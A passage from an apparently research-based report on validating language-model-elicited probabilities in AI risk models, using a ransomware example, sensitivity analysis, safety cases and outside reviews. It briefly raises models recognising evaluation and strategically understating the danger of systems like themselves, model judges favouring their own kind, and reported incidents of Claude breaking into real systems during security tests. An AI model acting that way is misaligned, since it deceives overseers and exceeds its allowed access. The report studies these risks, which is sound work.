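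| Independent review of the graph | Missing, reversed or extra arrows | Review by other experts | Proposed |

Human protocols also include steps that have no equivalent for language models. For example, SHELF asks experts to declare their interests, which a language model can't usefully do, even though the company that trained it may benefit from a low estimate of its risks.

### What the early checks involve

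The definition comes first because any ambiguity in it carries over to the later checks. In the ransom case, most panelists on both base models misread the question in the same way, so repeating the question on a second model would have seemed to confirm the wrong figure. A definition of the share of high-capability attackers has to specify which groups count as high-capability, what period it covers, and whether the share is of attempts or of groups.

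The analyst should set aside some seed questions for a final test. The analyst can use the others to choose a prompt or to widen the intervals by conformal recalibration, but a score on those questions will then overstate performance.

Hiding the variables' names shows whether an estimate depends on the subject matter. Zou and Liu also tried giving the model false information. On the New York house sales, they replaced the column names with neutral labels and shuffled the descriptions, and the priors followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. When they kept the real column names and shuffled only the descriptions, the priors barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. An analyst who redefines a variable but keeps its familiar name may therefore get a prior based on the old meaning.

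The analyst should choose the rewordings before seeing any answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested for anchoring in 2,430 ways by varying the model, the system prompt, the distance and placement of the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers. The conclusions differed, so an analyst who chooses the rewordings after seeing the answers can find a version that makes the estimate look robust.

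Rewording a prompt is better for revealing a problem than for fixing it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). More reasoning did not reduce anchoring.

An analyst can test whoever reviews the graph by planting false arrows and deleting true ones, which extends a test that Murray and colleagues ran on one reviewer. Ten planted errors would make a much stronger test than the three they used. The reviewer also has to be independent. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe objected to one organisation both advising an AI developer and auditing it. Some suggested that developers should produce at least the baseline risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge those models.

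### Simulating data from the priors

A prior predictive check simulates the data that a model expects before it has seen any. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) gives the distribution of these data as

π(*y*) = ∫ π(*y*|θ) π(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the model's uncertain entries and *y* for the data. The analyst draws a value for each entry from its prior, simulates a year of attacks with those values, and repeats this many times. Someone who knows the field then judges whether the simulated years look realistic.

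Suppose insurers' records show 17 encryptions a year but not who caused them, so a language model has to supply the probability that a low-capability attacker gets into a network. It gives Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 0.1 and looks cautious. Simulated years using this prior, with the other pre-release entries unchanged, average 36 encryptions, and only about one in ten has 17 or fewer. The prior evidently puts too much weight on high values. A reviewer who looked only at the mean could easily miss this, since few people know roughly how often unskilled attackers succeed.

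*PriorWeaver* (2025), a tool for human analysts, relies on the idea that people know more about observable outcomes than about a model's parameters. It draws ten sets of parameters from the analyst's priors and shows the outcomes each set predicts. The analyst may then notice, for example, that the priors allow negative incomes.

A prior predictive check is much weaker for the share of high-capability attackers after release. With a Beta(4, 6) prior, which has a mean of 0.4, 90% of simulated years have between about 13 and 44 encryptions. That range is plausible, and it would seem just as plausible if the true share were 0.25. The check can reject priors that imply implausible outcomes, but it misses many wrong priors because their outcomes are plausible.

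How the analyst responds to a failed check also matters. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes elicitation as a loop in which the expert runs test queries and adjusts the network until satisfied with the answers. An analyst who keeps re-asking a language model until the output looks right will end up modelling their own expectations. Choosing the test queries and acceptable range beforehand and keeping every rejected version both limit this. If the analyst changes a prior to fit the 17 recorded encryptions, they can't also use those records to update it.

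Once outcomes are known, the analyst can check whether they were very improbable under the prior. Under Beta(40, 60), high-capability attackers should make about eight of 20 traced attempts. The probability of five or fewer is 15%, so the five in the example don't contradict the prior. Three or fewer would contradict it, because the probability of that result is only 2.5%. But a prior can pass this test on 20 cases and still be badly wrong. If the true share were 0.25, the analyst would see three or fewer only 23% of the time.

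### Which entries drive the result

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output depends on each entry. In the ransomware model, the projected increase in yearly losses is

$500 million × *p* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*i*ₕ*e*ₕ − *i*ₗ*e*ₗ).

The $500 million is the number of attempts times the average payment, and *p* is the probability of payment. The shares of high-capability attackers before and after release are *s*₀ and *s*₁. The probability of intrusion is *i*, and the probability of encryption after intrusion is *e*, each with a subscript for high- or low-capability attackers.

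One-at-a-time analysis changes a single entry and holds the others fixed. The usual summary is the sensitivity value, the size of the output's slope at the entry's current value. The table gives this value per percentage point, then the change in the output when the entry moves by one standard deviation. All the standard deviations are invented except the one for *s*₁, which comes from Beta(4, 6).

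| Entry | Value and standard deviation | Change per point | Change per standard deviation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share after release, *s*₁ | 0.40 ± 0.15 | $67,500 | $1.00 million | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Encryption, high capability, *e*ₕ | 0.60 ± 0.15 | $25,000 | $0.38 million | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Intrusion, high capability, *i*ₕ | 0.10 ± 0.02 | $150,000 | $0.30 million | 0.06 | 0.11 |
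| Share before release, *s*₀ | 0.20 ± 0.03 | $67,500 | $0.20 million | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Payment, *p* | 0.25 ± 0.02 | $54,000 | $0.11 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Encryption, low capability, *e*ₗ | 0.30 ± 0.10 | $5,000 | $0.05 million | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Intrusion, low capability, *i*ₗ | 0.020 ± 0.004 | $75,000 | $0.03 million | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The share after release contributes far more uncertainty to the model's output than the probability of intrusion by high-capability attackers does. The output is most sensitive to the intrusion probability, but data already narrow that probability to within a few percentage points.

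The last two columns come from global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the entries at once. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, adapt a standard version of it, the Sobol indices, to the entries of probability tables. For an output *f* and an entry θᵢ, the two indices are

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*f*|θᵢ]) / Var(*f*) and *T*ᵢ = E[Var(*f*|all other entries)] / Var(*f*).

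The first-order index, *S*ᵢ, is the share of the output's variance that the analyst would expect to remove by learning entry *i* exactly. The total index, *T*ᵢ, is the share the analyst would expect to remain after learning every other entry exactly, so it also counts entry *i*'s interactions with the others.

The projected increase has a standard deviation of $1.20 million. Learning the share after release would reduce this to about $0.66 million, while learning the other six entries would reduce it only to $1.06 million. Entries with a very small total index can stay at any reasonable value, so experts don't need to spend time on low-capability attackers.

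One-at-a-time analysis can miss interactions. Suppose the language model had answered that the release would leave the share at 0.2. The projected increase would be zero whatever the other probabilities were, so the sensitivity value of the encryption probability would also be zero. Its total index would still be 0.07, because encryption matters when the share also varies. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli give the example of a disease that depends on two medical tests. The sensitivity values for the tests are only 0.015 and 0.060, but the probability of disease rises steeply when both tests become more likely to be positive.

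These indices are reliable only if the standard deviations that go into them are. If the language model had given its overconfident Beta(40, 60), the first-order index for the share after release would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.26, below the 0.33 for encryption by high-capability attackers. Analysts would then have directed the experts to the wrong question. They should therefore use seed questions to correct the standard deviations before ranking the entries.

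The calculation above also assumes that errors in different entries are independent, which is doubtful when one language model supplies several of the entries. If the errors in the share after release and in the encryption probability had a correlation of 0.5, the mean projected increase would rise from $1.35 million to $1.49 million. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and that most current risk models assume independence. They see this as a reason to use models with fewer parameters.

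### Testing the most important entry

An analyst with a budget for only one human panel should use it on the share after release. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's earlier paper, *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2021), helps with the related choice of what to observe. Its method measures how strongly evidence about each variable would influence the quantity of interest, and they demonstrated it on networks for project risk and reliability engineering.

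Experiments can test parts of a risk model even when nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and suggest using uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The analyst should compare the trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because afterwards the two will agree partly because the estimate uses that result.

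A trial can test what an answer of 0.4 for the share of high-capability attackers implies, although it can't measure that share directly. Low-capability attackers make 80% of attempts before release. If the number of attempts stays the same, the share can rise from 0.2 to 0.4 only if a quarter of those attempts become as effective as high-capability ones. The projected increase reaches the $1 million limit if 18.5% of them do. Suppose 100 novices use the AI system in a trial and ten reach the standard of high-capability attackers, while nobody in a control group does. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, so even the upper end is just below 18.5%. The estimated share after release would be 0.28 instead of 0.4, and the projected increase would be $0.54 million. The trial provides evidence that doesn't come from a language model's training data, but its volunteers are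 not criminals, and it doesn't measure whether the AI system might attract newcomers to crime.

### Why a stable model can be wrong

The workshop's participants also proposed measures of a risk model's internal quality for use when no outcomes exist, including sensitivity analysis and the stability of Shapley values. Shapley values divide a change in the model's output among the variables that caused it. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the variables could change.

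Suppose a language model estimates that the AI system will raise the share of high-capability attackers from 0.2 to 0.4 and their probability of encryption from 0.6 to 0.75. Expected losses then rise by $2.1 million. The change in share adds $1.35 million if it is made first and $1.73 million if it is made second, so its Shapley value is the average, $1.54 million, and the Shapley value of the change in encryption probability is the remaining $0.56 million. If the order of importance stays the same when the analyst uses different elicited inputs, Jackson and colleagues regard the elicited model's structure as at least internally coherent.

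Suppose a second language model answers 0.28 and 0.66. The Shapley values are then $0.57 million for the share and $0.18 million for encryption. The share still ranks first, and it accounts for 76% of the increase, compared with 73% before. But the total is now $0.75 million, which is under the $1 million limit, so at least one of the two totals is badly wrong.

Jackson and colleagues state that these measures don't guarantee accuracy. Stability means that changing the inputs has little effect, so it can't reveal an error that all the inputs share, and language models have many errors in common. It also can't reveal a missing arrow, because the arrow is missing in every run. Sensitivity analysis is still useful for showing where an error would do little harm.

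Language models may also come to recognise when someone is evaluating them, and Jackson and colleagues worry that the models could then bias their estimates strategically. A model could answer seed questions accurately and still understate the danger of systems like itself, and none of the nine checks would reliably detect this. The workshop did not settle what standard of validation would be enough.

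### Reasons that omit what produced the number

A language model can explain every estimate in writing, but the explanations may not describe how it reached those estimates, so auditing them is not a substitute for testing the estimates. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes plausible reasons, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which describe what produced the answer. In the ransom case, for example, one panel's written reasons never mentioned the figure it had started from.

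Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured this gap in a small model trained for forecasting. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. They averaged only three replies per prompt, so some of the forecast movements may also be due to chance. When they instead inserted a false article, the model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12.

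When forced to answer without reasoning first, a larger model from the same family gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions and stated almost the same confidence. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to justify an answer the model had already reached.

Reading the network's internal signals may help. A simple classifier trained on the smaller model's signals predicted the direction of the forecast's change in 84% of cases, including most of those where the reasoning gave no indication of it. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by changing the prompt and observing the model's response, found no benefit from interpretability tools on a similar small model. Analysts usually can't see a commercial model's internal signals, so removing evidence is the more practical audit for them.

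Human experts' written reasons are incomplete too. In the ransomware study, according to Lorenz and Fritz, only 0.6% of the human experts' written reasons mentioned the panel's average or the feedback, yet the spread of their estimates shrank by about a quarter after they received the feedback. With a language model, though, an analyst can remove one piece of evidence, rerun the model and see whether the estimate changes. Written reasons are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. If the reason given for an estimate of 0.4 cites an incident report, the analyst can delete the report and ask again.

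### Tracking assumptions after the tests

A model that passes these checks can still go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind every parameter, the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. In the ransomware model, one assumption behind the 0.6 for encryption by high-capability attackers is that companies' defences stay as they are. If modellers have access to threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI systems, they could use them to identify assumptions that no longer hold.

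Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that events should trigger updates in addition to any regular schedule. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, new capability tests and the failure of a core assumption. Replacing the language model that supplied the estimates should be another trigger, since its successor may be biased in a different direction. Asking the questions again takes minutes, but the analyst also has to repeat the seed questions and the other checks.

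## What safety cases and automated decisions require of such a model

When a developer uses an elicited model to justify a release, or lets software act on its output, someone has to be responsible for the numbers in the model. The amount of evidence needed to support those numbers depends on the decision.

### An elicited number in a safety argument

A safety case consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) also use side-claims and defeaters. A side-claim states the assumption that makes a step in the argument valid, and a defeater is a reason to doubt a step. In their example, a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the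 system down, establish the seven-day limit only if staff move from one task to the next without delay, which is the side-claim. One defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure.

In the ransomware case, the claim is that release adds no more than $1 million a year to losses, and the Bayesian network is the argument. Suppose the language model outputs 0.3 for the share of high-capability attackers after release, which implies an increase of $0.68 million. By itself, this answer is evidence only of what the language model outputs. To use it as evidence about attackers, the developer needs the side-claim that this language model, prompted in this way, produces accurate answers to questions of this kind. Good scores on seed questions support the side-claim. Its defeaters include seed questions from a different field and an update to the language model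 since the test.

A developer may also want a separate number for how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Barrett and colleagues compared this number to the track record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine come true 19 times in 20. They proposed getting these numbers from language models too. Their panel had 50 simulated experts, all running on GPT-4o-mini, who gave estimates for up to five rounds and stopped early once the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points. On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human crowd's. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers varied less between rounds, so one that kept repeating the same wrong answer would get the most weight.

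A panel that may stop while its members still differ by several percentage points is too coarse for a safety case, because it can hardly distinguish 99.3% confidence from 95%. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the fragment (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment is only about 70%. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same requirement without assuming independence (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%). The requirement might be less strict if several different arguments supported the same claim.

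The developer has to defend all these numbers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes safety cases as an approach in which the organisation that writes the case takes ownership of the risks. It can't pass that responsibility to a language model. Since a language model's explanations are unreliable, the developer has to rely on test results. Even good results may not persuade policymakers, whom Jackson and colleagues expect to trust an automated estimate less than an expert's, whatever its accuracy.

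### Why the prior matters most when failures are rare

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard against requests for ransomware code, and the safeguard blocks them all. If the prior for the safeguard's failure probability is Beta(1, *b*), the posterior after *n* attempts without a failure is Beta(1, *b* + *n*), with mean 1/(1 + *b* + *n*). The table compares two priors that a language model might give.

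| | Beta(1, 999) | Beta(1, 99,999) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability before testing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean after 1,000 trials without failure | 5 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean after 1,000 trials with one failure | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, before testing | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| The same chance after 1,000 trials without failure | 18% | 99.996% |

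The same test results give failure probabilities that differ by a factor of 50, depending on the prior. With the second prior, the estimate would be 1 in 50,000 even if a failure occurred during testing.

The trials also cannot show which prior is better, because a run of 1,000 trials without failure has a probability of 99% under the second prior and 50% under the first, a ratio of only two to one. Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so a reviewer may accept either prior.

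A high final probability can therefore hide how little the tests contributed. One measure of the weight of evidence that Barrett and colleagues discuss is the probability of a claim after seeing the evidence minus its probability before. For the claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the trials add almost nine percentage points under the first prior and less than a thousandth of a point under the second. If a safety case uses the second prior and reports 99.996% confidence "after 1,000 successful tests", almost all of that confidence comes from the prior.

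### Assuming the worst prior that fits

Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can't justify a complete prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method considers every prior consistent with them and reports the most pessimistic result (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

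Suppose the assessor keeps just one fact from the second prior above, a 90% chance that the failure probability is at most 2.3 in 100,000. Before testing, the worst prior that fits puts the other 10% on a safeguard that always fails. After 1,000 trials without failure, this is no longer the worst case, because such a safeguard would have failed at once. The worst prior now puts 90% on exactly *a* = 2.3 in 100,000 and 10% on about *q* = 1 in 940. A safeguard that fails once in 940 attempts is bad enough to raise the average, and still has a 35% chance of passing every trial. The posterior mean is

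[0.9*a*(1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1*q*(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9(1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰],

or about 6 in 100,000. That is six times the estimate from the complete prior, and the difference comes entirely from details of the curve that nobody had justified.

However, the method assumes the stated belief is correct. If the 90% should have been 50%, the result would be about 3 in 10,000, five times higher. A language model could realistically make an error this large, since the 95% intervals that Hobor and colleagues tested contained the true value at most 44% of the time.

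The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same failure probability, that trials are independent, and that the tests resemble real use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) makes the first two assumptions to derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, while Salako and Zhao allow for correlated tests. The third assumption is the most doubtful for misuse, because criminals look for requests that get past a safeguard and then reuse them. The safeguard's failure rate could therefore be far higher in use than in testing.

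The method helps little when there are no trials. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the share of high-capability attackers after release will be at most 0.35. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% probability on a share of 0.35 and 10% on a share of 1, which gives a mean of 0.415 and a projected increase of $1.45 million. The system therefore fails the $1 million limit, even though the expert is 90% sure it meets the limit.

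### Doubts about numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of which use Bayesian networks. Proponents had usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, and only two of the twelve had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases where each technique gives an implausible answer, and found such cases for nine of them.

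For example, one of the techniques computes confidence that software is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that it meets the specification. If the proof is perfect but the specification is certainly wrong, an average with equal weights is still halfway up the scale, although the software does the wrong thing.

They concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They accept that a technique with known counterexamples could still be better on average than unaided judgement, but showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Nine years later, Barrett and colleagues still found credible numbers very hard to obtain. They recommend doing the calculation anyway because looking for doubts improves the safety case, but that benefit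 doesn't justify relying on a result above 95% to release a system.

### Language models judging language models

A language model that supplies the numbers used to judge language models may share the blind spots of the models being judged, or it may favour models like itself. The second risk is more speculative, but developers already use their own models in related ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk from Anthropic's own models.

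The best reply to the objection is outside data. An uplift trial with human volunteers can expose an error in a language model's estimate, whatever caused it. In the earlier example, a trial lowered the estimated share of high-capability attackers from 0.4 to 0.28. But this only works for entries that a trial can measure. Seed questions are also outside data, but a model that detects a test could still pass them.

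Using a language model from a different company should reduce any favouritism towards the system under assessment. It helps much less with shared blind spots, because models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

Human review helps only if the reviewers have independent information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of such review. It describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A search by AI agents led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these, and a fourth incident in them, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

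Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four known incidents served as seed questions, which test a method on cases with known answers, but four are too few for a strong test. A scan that misses a quarter of such incidents would still find all four 32% of the time. Planting more known cases among the transcripts would have made the test stronger.

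Reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case.

Jackson and colleagues think language models can still be used as estimators despite the circularity, because human experts are scarce. They call for combining the models with other methods and human oversight. For a safety case, a reasonable minimum is that no entry that could reverse the conclusion should rest on language models alone.

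### When software acts on the number

Suppose that acting causes a loss of size *C* and prevents a harm of size *H*, which would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Not acting causes an average harm of *pH*, so the software should act when *p* is above *C*/*H*. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 100, the threshold is 1%.

If the language model gives 0.5%, the software does nothing. If the true probability is 2%, that is the wrong choice, because the expected loss is 2 from doing nothing and 1 from acting. The same fourfold error doesn't change the choice if the language model gives 5% and the true probability is 20%, because the software acts in either case. The developer therefore needs to test calibration near the threshold, where an average score over all questions may not reveal a problem. The threshold also depends on how well the action works, and rises to 2% if the action prevents the harm only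 half the time.

Referring some cases to a human can help even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose that in 80% of the cases where the language model's estimate is 0.5%, the true probability is 0.1%, and in the other 20% it is 2.1%, so the average is 0.5%. A reviewer who could tell the cases apart would act only on the riskier ones and save 1.1 on each, or an average of 0.22 per case reviewed. Review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.22 per case.

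A simple rule is to refer a case to a person when the interval around the estimate includes the threshold. In the ransomware example, the language model's stated interval was entirely above the 0.35 limit, so the rule would refer the case only after conformal recalibration widened the interval to include the limit. Because an overconfident model gives intervals that are too narrow, the rule fails to refer some of the cases that most need human review.

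Monitoring is slow to reveal wrong estimates when harms are rare. When the software acts to prevent a harm, nobody learns whether it would have happened otherwise, so only the cases the software leaves alone can test its estimates. Among 200 such cases rated at 0.5%, one harm should occur on average, compared with four if the true probability is 2%. An alarm set to go off at the fourth harm would do so about 2% of the time if the 0.5% estimate were right, and would miss the fourfold error 43% of the time. If the true probability is 2%, leaving the 200 cases alone would cost 400 on average, twice as much as acting on all of them.

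An update to the language model can make an old correction harmful. Suppose the operator learns that the correct figure is usually 2% when the model gives 0.5%, and starts multiplying its answers by four. If the next version is well calibrated, the correction turns an accurate 0.5% into 2%, and the software accepts a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The operator should keep the old version running until the new one has answered the same seed questions, then count how many decisions would change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that lasts from a system's early development until its retirement. If a language model supplied some of the numbers, the document has to cover that model's updates too.

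### What rules and reviewers ask for

Current rules call for risk assessments but give little guidance on where the probabilities should come from. Measure 3.3 of the EU's code of practice, which applies to signatories that develop the most advanced models, sets a "state of the art" standard without defining it. California's SB 53 is more specific about harms. According to Jackson and colleagues, it covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and requires developers to publish their assessments. It largely leaves the method to the developer. A developer that used elicited numbers would presumably have to make its own case that they are good enough.

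METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside review from March, assessed whether the report's information was adequate and its analysis rigorous. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Reviewers can thus find a conclusion likely while judging the argument for it inadequate. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's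 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic's report mostly grades its claims in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four weaker claims justify the stronger one depends on how much they overlap, which is hard to check when the grades are words. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start out even, and each line of evidence is three times as probable without it as with it. Four independent lines would reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1%, but four versions of the same evidence would only reduce it to 25%.

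Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Elicited models could make safety claims easier to check, because an outsider can dispute a projected increase of $0.68 million more easily than the word "low". But they don't settle how to measure the risk, and a precise figure can make a weak method look rigorous.

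### Matching the evidence to the use

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Directional estimates or lower bounds may be enough for choosing between mitigations, but enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds. The table applies this to elicited models, with stricter evidence requirements further down.

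| Use | Evidence needed | In the ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a risk | Clear definitions, and labels on every elicited number | A draft graph reveals that "mean ransom" has two readings |
| Ranking mitigations | The same order with other language models, wordings and plausible graphs | Tested backups reduce losses more than staff training in every version |
| Setting or enforcing a threshold | Seed questions from the same field, corrected intervals, and outside data on the most important entries | The whole corrected interval for the share is below 0.35 |
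| Claiming safety | All of the above, direct tests, coverage of other serious harms, independent review and monitoring | An uplift trial supports a low share, and reviewers can see the data |

A stable ranking can still be wrong if an error affects one option more than another, as the narrow ranges did in SaferAI's models. A ranking therefore also needs a check for such errors.

Missing scenarios are a further problem for thresholds and safety claims. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. In the uplift trial, the projected increase in ransomware losses was within the $1 million limit. That result may support a claim about ransomware against the companies covered, but a claim that the system is safe to release would also have to cover phishing, espionage and every other serious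 use that the model omits.
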